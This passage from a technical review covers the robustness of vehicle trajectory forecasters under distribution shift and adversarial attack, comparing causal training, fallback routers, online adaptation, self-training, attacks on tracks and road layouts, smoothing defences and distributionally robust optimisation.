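One method is to compare locations, because a false cue such as the number of parked cars may hold in one city and fail in another. In *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2022) keep the data from different locations separate during training and add an invariance loss that discourages such cues. They divide the hidden influences on motion into invariant variables, spurious features and "style confounders", and give style its own part of the network so that it can be adjusted for a new location. They report that their method is more accurate than earlier models on out-of-distribution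 data.

CaDeT, a forecaster from 2024, needs no labels for location. Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, in *CaDeT*, split the network's attention into two opposite sets of weights:

$$\alpha_C=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \alpha_S=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{-qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $qk^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$ measures how relevant each neighbour is to the road user, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors $q$ and $k$. If two neighbours score 2 and 0, the first set of weights is 0.88 and 0.12, and the second is 0.12 and 0.88. The first set produces a "causal" summary of the scene and the second a "spurious" one.

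During training, the method replaces the spurious summary with many random variations, whose spread it estimates from the current batch of scenes. It then minimises

$$L+\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_i\big[L_i\big],$$

where L is the usual loss using only the causal summary, and $L_i$ is the loss when the network also receives variation i. A large variance means that the forecasts depend on the spurious summary. Once trained, CaDeT forecasts from the causal summary alone.

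This procedure cannot guarantee that the cues it labels "causal" are actually causal. The network's attention determines what goes into each summary, so a false cue that attracts strong attention ends up on the causal side. Only the variance penalty counteracts this, and only indirectly.

CaDeT's best result comes from the deletion test of Roelofs and colleagues, which removes road users that labellers judged irrelevant. For models trained on all road users, the deletions changed the error in a scene by an average of 8% of the original error for CaDeT, about 20% for MTR and 27% for SceneTransformer. CaDeT was nearly as accurate as SceneTransformer on the original scenes, so it did not give up accuracy for this stability.

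The test on new cities is harder to interpret. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues trained CaDeT on Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin and tested it on the other three cities in Argoverse 2. Its average error was 0.64 m, compared with 0.71 m for a version trained and tested on all six cities. A forecaster should not do better on cities it has never seen, so the unseen cities were probably easier for it. Forecast-MAE, the only other model in the test, did worse on unseen cities, as expected, with an error of 0.90 m compared with 0.84 m on seen ones. CaDeT was the more accurate of the two, but the test provides little evidence of how much a real shift would increase its error.

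In *OOD Generalization of Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, He, Wan and colleagues (2026) present a newer causal method that adds a module to existing forecasters. The module separates features they expect to be stable, such as driving style and social interaction, from features that vary with the location, such as road geometry. Two extra loss terms pull the original forecaster's internal values and outputs towards those of a second decoder that uses only the stable features.

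One study tested six forecasters on the INTERACTION dataset, which it divided into eleven subsets by place and road type. The headline improvement is 12.75%, but the gains on held-out data are much smaller. Average error fell by between 1% and 4% on a held-out set of intersections and a held-out set of roundabouts, and by about 4% when the forecasters were trained on three subsets and tested on the other eight.

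All six forecasters also improved more on familiar intersections and roundabouts than on the held-out ones. For DS-STT, a Transformer, the average error at roundabouts fell by 13% on familiar subsets and 3% on the held-out one. The module improved forecasts in general, but the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes grew. He and colleagues also report gains of 1% to 5% on transfer to NGSIM, but the tables for the two transfer tests list identical errors on familiar scenes under different model names, so the results for individual models are unreliable.

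The two groups also disagree about driving style, which He and colleagues count among the stable features and Liu and colleagues treat as changing between places. If drivers in a new city leave smaller gaps, a forecaster trained to treat style as fixed will be wrong in the situations where it relies on interaction. Invariant training suits shifts in irrelevant features but does not protect against a conditional shift in the behaviour it treats as stable.

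### Falling back to constant velocity

A badly wrong forecast can be worse than no forecast. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) moved the forecasting model MTR between the Waymo and Argoverse datasets without retraining and compared it with a rule that assumes each car keeps its current velocity. They also trained a router, a second network that takes the scene and both forecasts as input and selects one of the forecasts.

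The router trains alongside MTR. For each car, it learns to give a higher score to whichever forecast, MTR's or the constant-velocity one, came closer to the true path. MTR forecasts poorly early in training, so the router's training data includes many bad neural forecasts that a finished model would rarely produce on familiar data. The table gives the average error (minADE) in metres.

| Forecast | Tested on Argoverse | Tested on Waymo |
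|---|---|---|
| MTR trained on the same dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| MTR trained on the other dataset | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch based on disagreement between three MTR models | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |

On Argoverse, a single straight-line forecast at constant speed beat the best of six paths from a network trained on Waymo. A router that chose between the two forecasts case by case beat both, whether the network was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse or the reverse. It also beat a switch based on disagreement between models.

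These gains depend on how badly MTR failed. Its final error on Argoverse rose from 0.84 to 12.88 m, a fifteenfold increase, when it was trained on Waymo instead of Argoverse. Yao and colleagues found increases of 45% to 94% for two other forecasters moved between Waymo and Argoverse 2, after matching the history length and the map details. The datasets and horizons differ, but the contrast suggests that part of MTR's failure came from how the datasets present a scene, not from differences in driving. Constant velocity would seldom beat a forecaster that had lost only half its accuracy.

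The router can only choose between two forecasts, so it cannot help when both are wrong. With the router, the error on Argoverse was still seven times that of an MTR trained on that dataset. Li and colleagues also found that the router made forecasts slightly worse on familiar data, because it sometimes rejected a good one. Fallback can therefore limit the error from large shifts of any kind, provided that the other cars keep moving much as they were.

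### Learning while driving

*T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues) updates a forecaster while it is in use. It takes a scene from three or six seconds earlier, whose outcome the vehicle has now observed, and trains the network on it before the next forecast.

Training on a handful of recent scenes can damage what a network learned from many thousands. Earlier methods avoided this by updating only the last layer. Park and colleagues update all the layers but add a second task, in which the network must reconstruct parts of the tracks and lanes that the method hides. When a network trained on nuScenes was adapted to Lyft's recordings, updating all layers on the forecast error alone gave an average error of 0.94 m, worse than the 0.86 m from updating only the decoder. Updating all layers with the second task reduced the error to 0.78 m.

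T4P also keeps a separate learned vector, or token, for every road user in view. A token can record that one driver accelerates more sharply than others. When a scene ends, the method averages the tokens for each type of road user and uses those averages as the starting tokens in the next scene.

| Trained on → used on | Seconds forecast | Average error without adaptation | With T4P |
|---|---|---|---|
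| INTERACTION → Lyft | 3 | 1.39 m | 0.39 m |
| INTERACTION → nuScenes | 3 | 1.05 m | 0.54 m |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 | 0.43 m | 0.34 m |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 | 1.12 m | 0.78 m |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 | 1.15 m | 1.00 m |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 | 0.62 m | 0.55 m |

The reductions range from 12% to 72%. The largest come from forecasters trained on INTERACTION, a small dataset, and the smallest from those trained on Waymo. The comparison does not include a forecaster trained directly on the new dataset, so it does not show how much of the gap remains.

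Adaptation works less well for long forecasts. The tokens reduced the error by 33% in a three-second test and 17% in a six-second one. Park and colleagues attribute this to the number of frames in a scene, which averaged 200 in the first test and 33 in the second. Much of that difference comes from the sampling rate, since the scenes lasted about 20 and 16 seconds. The delay may matter more, because the first result of a six-second forecast arrives after six seconds, which leaves only about ten seconds in which to use it.

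T4P can in principle handle both covariate and conditional shift, because it learns from what road users actually did. But the shift has to last long enough for it to adapt. It can adapt to a city where drivers brake late, but not to a single tow truck pulling a pickup backwards in the time before the autonomous vehicle has to pass it.

### Learning from a new city before driving there

A company can also adapt a forecaster before deploying its vehicles. Zhang and colleagues' method, STraj, assumes that the company has scenes from the new city but not the trajectories that followed. It uses the forecaster's own predictions in place of the missing trajectories.

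The method first trains the model on the old city, hiding some road users and lanes so that the model depends less on any one of them. During further training, the model repeatedly forecasts the scenes from the new city. When a forecast is among the more confident half and resembles an earlier one for the same road user, the method uses the more confident of the two as the training target for the next round. Another loss term trains the model to represent road users with similar paths similarly, whichever city they come from.

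The table gives the final error, in metres, for the best of six paths. The last row shows ordinary training on the city used for testing.

| Method | LaneGCN, Miami → Pittsburgh | LaneGCN, Pittsburgh → Miami | HPNet, Miami → Pittsburgh | HPNet, Pittsburgh → Miami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.67 | 4.82 | 2.28 | 3.89 |
| Frenet coordinates | 2.58 | 3.68 | 2.39 | 3.12 |
| STraj | 2.59 | 2.79 | 1.84 | 2.25 |
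| Trained on the test city | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.35 |

STraj closed 60% of the gap for LaneGCN and 65% for HPNet from Pittsburgh to Miami. In the opposite direction, it closed 42% for HPNet but only 7% for LaneGCN. ICON, a self-training method designed for images, did better than STraj for LaneGCN from Miami to Pittsburgh, with an error of 2.41 m. LaneGCN's average single-path error in Miami even rose, from 2.68 to 2.89 m.

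Leaving out the future trajectories makes the problem harder than it usually is in practice. A company that has driven sensor-equipped cars through Miami has recorded what happened after each moment and can train on those recordings. Zhang and colleagues justify leaving the futures out by the cost of annotating tracks. Annotation does cost money when people have to correct the tracking software's output, but training on even imperfect tracks of what drivers did would probably improve the forecaster more than training on its own predictions.

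### More data, or more varied data?

Two of these papers reject scaling up as a remedy without testing it. Li and colleagues argue that a larger model would not reduce overfitting and might worsen it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that large models and datasets do not solve the problem. Neither study trains the same architecture at several sizes and compares the errors on an unfamiliar dataset.

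More training data made Forecast-MAE less vulnerable to attack in tests by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues. They trained it and CaDeT, a causal method, on half of Argoverse 2 and on all of it, then altered the observed tracks to increase the forecast error. The attack raised Forecast-MAE's average error by 55%, from 0.76 to 1.18 m, with half the data and by 23% with all of it. CaDeT's error rose by about 20% in both cases, so the causal method helped more with half the data.

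The paper reports that CaDeT's average absolute change per scene was 0.087 m with all the data, but that its average error rose by 0.140 m. At least one of these figures is wrong, because the average absolute change can't be smaller than the change in average error.

The deletion test supports the same conclusion. CaDeT's average change was 0.037 m with half the Waymo data and 0.026 m with all of it. Roelofs and colleagues had found a similar improvement for MultiPath++. More recordings of the same kind evidently make a forecaster less sensitive to small disturbances of familiar scenes.

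Larger training sets do not reliably prepare a forecasting model for another dataset. Yao and colleagues found that Waymo's larger training set did not lead to better transfer, though harder test scenes in Argoverse 2 seem to explain much of that result.

The variety of training scenes may matter more than their number. Without adaptation, HPNet's error was 1.9 times that of a locally trained version in Pittsburgh and 2.9 times in Miami. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the Miami recordings, which contain more road users and lane segments, with counts spread more evenly across their range. A difference in the number of training scenes could also contribute. Separating the two effects would require training the same forecaster on equal numbers of scenes from one city and from several, then testing it on a city in neither set.

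### If an adversary chose the shift

Frenet coordinates greatly reduce the effect of unusual bends, but someone who wants the forecaster to fail could target the choice of centreline instead. Where several lanes meet, the method scores each one partly by the reciprocal of its average distance from the car's past track. Suppose a car has driven 0.4 m from the centre of a through lane and 0.6 m from the centre of an exit lane that is just splitting off. This part of the score is 2.5 for the through lane and 1.7 for the exit lane. If the car had driven 0.15 m closer to the exit lane, the values would be 1.8 and 2.2. The other part of the score compares shapes and would hardly differ while the lanes run side by side, so the method would choose the exit lane and measure the car's motion along the wrong centreline.

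Causal training still leaves a forecaster vulnerable to attacks on the true causes of a car's future path. The forecaster has to use the car's recent motion, which an attacker can alter. The 20% rise in CaDeT's error under attack came from altered tracks, not from irrelevant road users.

An attacker trying to defeat the router needs a scene in which both forecasts fail or the router picks the worse one. The constant-velocity forecast has no learned weaknesses, but it is easy to make it wrong. An error of 0.5 m/s in the final measured speed becomes a position error of 4 m after eight seconds, and a driver can also cause an error by approaching steadily and then braking.

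The adaptive methods give an attacker a way to change the forecaster. Anyone who can add scenes to the data collected in the new city could attack STraj. Its filter accepts forecasts that are confident and consistent, whether or not they are right. The filter also compares only the direction of forecasts, so two straight paths that point the same way count as a perfect match even if one is 10 m long and the other 30 m. An attacker would therefore look for scenes that produce the same mistake every time. Engineers do have time to inspect the data before the forecaster goes into a vehicle, though.

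T4P has no such pause, and Park and colleagues tested it only on ordinary recordings. Any driver near the vehicle supplies training data by driving. A hostile driver could slow down and stop several times, until the forecaster predicted a stop whenever that car slowed, and then slow down and accelerate into the vehicle's path. The method limits the size of each update, but at ten updates a second, a car that stays in view for 20 seconds can influence about 170 of them. Its influence can also carry over into the next scene, where every vehicle starts from an average of the previous scene's tokens. If the hostile car was one of ten vehicles, its token makes up a tenth of that average. A monitor that detects rising forecast errors might not raise an alarm during the preparation, because the forecaster's predictions of the hostile car would improve until the car changed its behaviour.

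## How do adversarial trajectories and road layouts make forecasters fail?

An adversarial example for a forecaster is a scene altered, within stated limits, to make the forecast as wrong as possible. Bending the road ahead can make forecasters predict off-road paths in more than 60% of scenes, and moving a car's observed track by a metre or less can more than double the forecast error. Altering the track adds less error when the new track must be one a real car could drive. In a test by Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), realistic limits on steering and acceleration reduced the average error under attack from about 4 m to 1 m, and to 0.25 m when the car also had to keep to its original maneuver.

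### An attack as an optimisation problem

Training and attacking a forecaster use the same loss in opposite directions. Training holds the scenes fixed and changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss. An attack holds $\theta$ fixed and changes one road user's observed track X by an amount $\delta$ to increase the loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(h_\theta(X+\delta,\,M),\,Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_t\rVert\le d,\;\; v_t\le v_{\max},\;\; |a_t|\le a_{\max}\;\text{ for all } t$$

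M is the map, Y is the recorded future, and d is the furthest any position may move. The altered track has speed $v_t$ and acceleration $a_t$. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then brings the track back within the limits.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can change. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. In most of the studies below, the attacker can change only how one car near the ego vehicle moves.

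Realism is the hardest part of the problem because a limit on position alone permits impossible driving. Acceleration depends on three successive positions:

$$a_t\approx\frac{p_{t+1}-2p_t+p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Suppose an attack moves only the middle of three consecutive positions, by 0.2 m. If the track is sampled twice a second, the implied acceleration changes by 1.6 m/s², which any car can manage. If it is sampled ten times a second, the change is 40 m/s², about four times what a sports car can achieve. A forecaster that fails on the second track has failed on motion no car could produce, and a simple filter could reject the track.

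The altered track must also suggest the same manoeuvre as the original. If the attack makes a car swerve towards the next lane, a forecast of a lane change may be correct.

### Bending the road

The first of these studies altered the map. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, rotated each Argoverse scene so that the car drove along the x-axis. They then shifted each map point $(s_x, s_y)$ sideways by an amount that depends on its distance ahead:

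$$\tilde{s}=\big(s_x,\;s_y+f(s_x-b)\big)$$

The function f is zero for negative values and b is 5 m, so the bend starts a little ahead of the car. Beyond that point, f produces a single turn, two opposite turns or a rippling road. In one example, the shift grows as $0.002u^3$ over the first 10 m of the bend, where u is the distance from its start. By then the lane has moved 2 m to the side, and it continues straight at 31° to its original direction.

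A car cannot take every bend at its recorded speed, so Bahari and colleagues compute the highest speed that tyre friction allows, $v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $R$ is the smallest radius of the bend and the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.7. In the example, $R$ is about 12.7 m, so the limit is 9.3 m/s (34 km/h). If the recorded car was faster, they slow its trajectory down.

Nobody has driven the altered road, so there is no recorded trajectory to compare with the forecast. Bahari and colleagues count the predicted points that fall outside the drivable area, and for each scene they search for the bend that causes the most of these off-road points. The table shows the share of scenes with at least one off-road point.

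| Forecaster | Original scenes | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based model, which follows the lane centre within the physical limits of a car, stayed on the road throughout, so the bends were drivable. The percentages for the neural forecasters make a typical failure look larger than it is, because a forecast counts as a failure if even one of its points is off the road. On average, 23% of LaneGCN's predicted points were off the road.

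Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks rely too little on the map. In most training scenes, the past track is enough to predict where the car is going, but here the bend begins after the track ends. The networks' predictions also left the road more often on left bends than on right ones, which may reflect an imbalance in the recordings.

To check whether such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues took 20,000 map squares, each 200 m wide, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They retrieved the squares most similar to their generated scenes and found real roads where LaneGCN failed in all four places. They show examples of failure and success but give no failure rate, so the check does not establish that such roads are common.

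Retraining LaneGCN on a mixture of original and generated scenes reduced the share of scenes with an off-road forecast from 66% to 46%, and the share of off-road points from 23% to 14%. Its final-position error on the original scenes stayed at 2.98 m. On gentle bends, the share of scenes with an off-road forecast fell only from 8% to 7%. The test used the same three kinds of bend as the retraining, so the improvement may not extend to other unusual layouts. When Bahari and colleagues added merging lanes to their method, 14% of scenes produced an off-road forecast.

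### Altering a car's recent track

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, altered one car's observed track without changing the road. They moved no position more than 1 m, which keeps a car in its lane if it started near the centre. They also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of their dataset averages. If an alteration broke a limit, they scaled all of it down until it complied.

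The attacks targeted three forecasters: FQA, which uses an LSTM, and GRIP++ and Trajectron++, which combine recurrent layers with other components. The tests used 100 scenes each from ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes. Across all combinations of forecaster and dataset, the average error rose by 167% and the final error by 150%. For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, the average error rose from 1.97 to 7.14 m. In 62% of attacks, the forecast moved more than 1.85 m, about half the width of a lane, in the chosen direction.

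With changes to each position limited to 0.2 m, the attack still raised the average error on ApolloScape by 86%, compared with 239% at a limit of 1 m. Misleading every forecast over three seconds was harder than misleading one, because the same track had to work for all of them. In that case, the average error rose by 142%. Removing the other road users from the scene made no clear difference to the error under attack.

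Keeping the network secret offers limited protection. Black-box attacks did about as well as white-box ones, and 90% of the tracks designed for one forecaster also raised the error of another.

Trajectron++ had the lowest error on unaltered tracks, but FQA did better under attack on ApolloScape and NGSIM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA's reliance on the last two positions, which leaves an attacker fewer inputs to exploit. Adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its average error by 22% on unaltered tracks and by 31% under attack, presumably because the attacker could not change the map.

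The attacked tracks tended to change acceleration often, so Zhang and colleagues added random alterations to the training tracks and smoothed tracks in both training and use. They report a 28% reduction in error under attack in their introduction, but 26% in their results section for the two remedies combined, with an 11% increase in error on ordinary tracks. The attacker in this test knew about the smoothing, which makes the result more credible. But if an attack multiplies the error by 3.4, as on ApolloScape, a 26% reduction still leaves it at about 2.5 times the normal level.

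Smoothing tracks only at test time, without retraining the forecaster, worked less well. It reduced error under attack by 13% but raised error on ordinary tracks by 28%. Smoothing only suspicious tracks reduced error under attack by 12% and raised ordinary error by only 6%. The detector that picked out suspicious tracks caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of ordinary tracks.

### A vehicle model inside the attack

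Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected in *AdvDO* that limits taken from the dataset are too loose. The highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², twice what a top sports car can achieve. The dataset also records only two positions a second, too few to calculate acceleration and curvature accurately.

AdvDO first reconstructs a denser, drivable track through the recorded positions. It then alters the track's acceleration and curvature, and a simple vehicle model converts these controls into positions. Because the vehicle model is differentiable, the attack can calculate how a small change in steering would affect the forecast error. Extra terms in the objective keep the track close to the original and away from other vehicles.

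Cao and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and the Transformer-based AgentFormer on 150 nuScenes scenes with six-second forecasts. They also ran Zhang and colleagues' attack, first with its original limits and then with realistic ones. The table gives the average error in metres for the model versions that use a map.

| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ | Tracks that break the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
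| None | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0% |
| Earlier attack, original limits | 2.34 | 2.53 | 10–12% |
| Earlier attack, realistic limits | 1.88 | 1.93 | 0% |
| AdvDO, present state fixed | 2.23 | 2.48 | 0% |
| AdvDO, only the starting state fixed | 3.39 | 3.20 | 0% |

Under realistic limits, the earlier attack raised the error by only about 3%. Under similar limits, AdvDO raised it by 85% for AgentFormer and 70% for Trajectron++, so much of the earlier attack's weakness came from its search method. A failed attack does not prove that a forecaster is robust. Final error rose less for AgentFormer (51%) than for Trajectron++ (109%), so these results do not show that either architecture is consistently more vulnerable.

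Much of AdvDO's effect came from changing the car's current position and motion. When the attack could not change these, the error rose by only 22% for AgentFormer and 32% for Trajectron++.

Cao and colleagues report that errors increased by more than 50% on general measures and 37% on planning-aware ones, which give an error more weight the more it would change the ego vehicle's plan. AgentFormer's weighted final error rose from 2.76 to 3.81 m.

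They also fed the attacked forecasts to two planners in simulation. When the vehicle replanned every half second, a rule-based planner collided in 12 of the 150 scenes and a more flexible one in 7. Without replanning, they collided in 26 and 10. Replanning appears to help, but the results do not give collision counts for the unaltered scenes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the attack caused. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not brake to avoid a crash.

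*AdvDO* used adversarial training as a remedy, adding attacked tracks to the training data. This reduced AgentFormer's average error under attack from 3.39 to 2.54 m. The attack had originally added 1.56 m of error, and the training removed 0.85 m of that, which matches the 54% gain in robustness that Cao and colleagues report. The miss rate fell from 44% to 36% under attack but rose from 28% to 35% on ordinary scenes, so the gap between the two narrowed partly because the forecaster became less accurate on ordinary driving. Training on the earlier, less realistic attack gave worse results on both kinds of scene.

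### Constraining the future as well as the past

An attack that changes only a car's past trajectory can also produce misleading error figures. Suppose a car is about to turn left, and the attack alters its approach so much that it can no longer make the turn. The forecaster predicts that it will go straight, which is now correct. But the error is still measured against the recorded left turn, so it is large.

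Schumann and colleagues altered the future track as well as the past one, keeping both close to the original. They tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator, turning either in front of or behind an oncoming autonomous vehicle. The forecaster used 1.2 seconds of observed motion to predict the next 1.2 seconds. The attack could change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the observed positions by at most 0.9 m.

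| Attack that maximises average error | Average error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions altered directly | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Attack of Zhang and colleagues | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Controls altered, past only | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls altered, future also constrained | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Zhang and colleagues' attack takes its limits from the dataset, which includes several collisions with extreme accelerations. This probably explains why the limits had so little effect here.

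The last row understates how much error an attack can cause. When Schumann and colleagues set the attack to maximise the final error instead, under the same limits, the average error reached 0.58 m. Maximising the average error directly had therefore failed to find a stronger attack.

Their second attack looks for a future in which the car hits the ego vehicle while the forecast still shows the two passing safely. With realistic controls, 72% of the altered futures ended in a collision, but only 1.8% of the predicted paths did, about the same as for unaltered tracks. The ego vehicle had 1.2 seconds left before a possible impact.

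This result is better evidence of a limit of forecasting than of a flaw in Trajectron++. The attack moved the observed track by at most 7 cm on average, so the forecaster received almost the same input as before an ordinary turn, but the driving that followed was different. A 2 m/s² difference in acceleration moves a car 1.4 m in 1.2 seconds, which can turn a near miss into a collision. As in a conditional shift, a forecaster cannot detect the danger from the input alone, though it could give the dangerous path a higher probability. Bending the road is closer to a covariate shift.

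### Attacks and defences in 2026

The 2025 experiments did not include a defence. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested one that needs no retraining. It adds random noise to the observed track 20 times, runs the forecaster on each copy, and averages the forecasts:

$$g(X)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}h_\theta(X+\varepsilon_i,\,M)$$

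Averaging helps if the attack depends on an exact track. If 2 of the 20 noisy copies still give an error of 5 m and the other 18 give 0.5 m, the averaged path is off by at most 0.95 m. Averaging could do harm when the copies produce forecasts of different maneuvers.

The benefit of smoothing varied between forecasters and places. At real German roundabouts, an attack with a 0.25 m limit raised the average error of Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 m. Adding noise in both training and operation reduced the error under attack to 0.49 m but tripled the error on unaltered tracks to 0.38 m. The same attack raised the error of ADAPT, a forecaster from 2023, only from 0.54 to 0.66 m. In simulated left turns, the best smoothing setting reduced the error of Trajectron++ under attack only from 0.66 to 0.64 m. For ADAPT, under a 1 m limit, smoothing reduced the error from 2.95 to 1.43 m without losing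 accuracy on unaltered tracks.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who learns only whether an altered track has succeeded, without access to the network's parameters or a numerical score. On nuScenes and ApolloScape, the method made the forecaster predict the wrong maneuver in 41% to 81% of attempts, with alterations below 0.45 m. When the attack aimed to increase prediction error instead, the error rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value.

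Li and colleagues set no explicit limits on acceleration or steering and argue that staying close to the original track keeps the motion realistic. The 2025 results show that it does not always do so, since directly altered positions moved by only 0.2 m on average but still implied accelerations above 50 m/s². The problem is less severe when positions are sampled twice a second instead of ten times, but the sparser data also make it harder to check whether a real car could follow the track.

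The forecasters in these tests are mostly old. *DTP-Attack* reports results for Trajectron++ and GRIP++, and the smoothing study adds ADAPT. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes a Transformer that learns to imitate recorded driving at intersections. Its error on unaltered tracks was about as low as that of two other types of model, but the three differed in how sensitive they were to attack. None of these three studies reports an attack on QCNet, MTR or MoCAR, so it remains uncertain how much such attacks affect the strongest recent Transformers. The closest comparison is Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' attack on Forecast-MAE.

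Some researchers have also moved on to systems that may not have a separate trajectory forecaster. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) covers attacks on systems that drive with a vision-language model and tests of planners that turn sensor data directly into a path.

### Would such scenes ever occur?

A forecaster's failure on an adversarial scene is weak evidence about real driving if the scene is unlikely to happen. The acceleration figures show that many published attacks have this problem. Some scenes from generative models also have it, even though these models learn to produce traffic from recordings. Cao and colleagues show an example from one such method, STRIVE, in which a car drives in the wrong lane to hit the autonomous vehicle.

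Researchers have responded to the objection that the altered roads and tracks are unrealistic. A rule-based model could drive the bent roads, and similar roads exist. Cao and colleagues asked five licensed drivers to judge 50 of their altered tracks, and on average the drivers thought about two of the 50 broke traffic rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that some ordinary tracks show the same changes in acceleration as attacked ones. Their detector's many false alarms support this, though tracks that share this feature can differ in others.

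Altered scenes can be useful for training even if they are rare. In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues used their vehicle model to generate realistic tracks that deviated forwards, backwards, left or right from the recorded ones. Adding these to AgentFormer's training data reduced its average error on ordinary scenes from 1.83 to 1.69 m. Implausible tracks would be less likely to help, but the result is only indirect evidence that the attacks are realistic, because these tracks were not designed to make the forecaster fail.

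These replies show at most that a scene is physically possible and looks normal, not that anyone would drive that way. Hagenus and colleagues also warn of a gap between simulated and real behaviour. Most of the experiments alter recorded tracks directly, which leaves out the errors of a real perception system. Those errors could hide an alteration of a few centimetres or worsen its effect. Zhang and colleagues reproduced one attack on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, but in a simulator.

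### One scene at a time

A realistic attack still leaves open how often its scenes would occur. The usual result is an average of separate worst cases:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_j}\;\ell\big(h_\theta(X_j+\delta_j,\,M_j),\,Y_j\big)$$

An attacker can alter every scene in the test set, choosing a separate alteration $\delta_j$ for each scene j. The limits restrict the size of each alteration, but not how many scenes are altered or whether the resulting mix of scenes resembles traffic in any real place. A vehicle would face this average error only if an attacker had altered every scene it encountered.

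How often LaneGCN's forecasts leave the road depends heavily on how common sharp bends are. If they leave it in 66% of scenes with a sharp bend and 1% of others, the overall rate is 1.1% where one scene in a thousand has such a bend, and 14% in a hill town where one in five does. The 14% is probably too high, because the 66% comes from tests on LaneGCN that chose the worst bend for each scene, while a real town has the same roads for every car. Estimating the loss in such a town requires limits on how the whole distribution of scenes may change.

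## What is an adversarially chosen distribution shift?

An adversarially chosen distribution shift is the change to the distribution of driving scenes, within a stated limit, that most increases a forecaster's average error. The limit may allow changes only to how often each recorded scene appears, or it may also allow changes to the scenes themselves. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its average error under the worst permitted shift. The general theory of DRO does not cover two choices that engineers must make to apply it to forecasting: how to measure the distance between two driving scenes, and how to determine what a road user does next if the adversary alters its past motion.

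### Training for the worst distribution

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the recordings. DRO instead solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x),\,y)\big],\qquad \mathcal{Q}=\{Q: D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho\}$$

Here x is the forecaster's input (tracks and map), y is the true future, $h_\theta$ is the forecaster with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. $\hat P$ is the training distribution, which gives each of the N recorded scenes a weight of 1/N. Q is any other distribution of scenes, and D measures how far it is from $\hat P$. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of $\hat P$. For a given $\theta$, the adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest expected loss, and training minimizes this loss over $\theta$. Agarwal and colleagues' forecasting game also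 sets a forecaster against an adversary.

With a radius of zero, the set contains only $\hat P$, and DRO reduces to ordinary training. Abdulsamad, Dorau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distributionally Robust Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertain Dynamics via Relative Entropy Trust-Regions* that at the other extreme, a set of all possible distributions gives classical robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case however unlikely it is. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach between these extremes to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

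### Changing the mix of recorded scenes

Suppose a forecaster's error depends only on the type of scene. The table shows the mix of scenes in its recordings, then the worst mix that each of four ambiguity sets allows.

| | Straight roads | Junctions | Merges | Roundabouts | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (minFDE) | 1 m | 2 m | 5 m | 12 m | |
| Recordings | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 1.42 m |
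| KL set, radius 0.24 | 63.6% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 12.4% | 2.9 m |
| Weights at most 5 times higher | 0% | 75% | 20% | 5% | 3.1 m |
| Weights at most 20 times higher | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 6.4 m |
| Any mix of the four types | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12 m |

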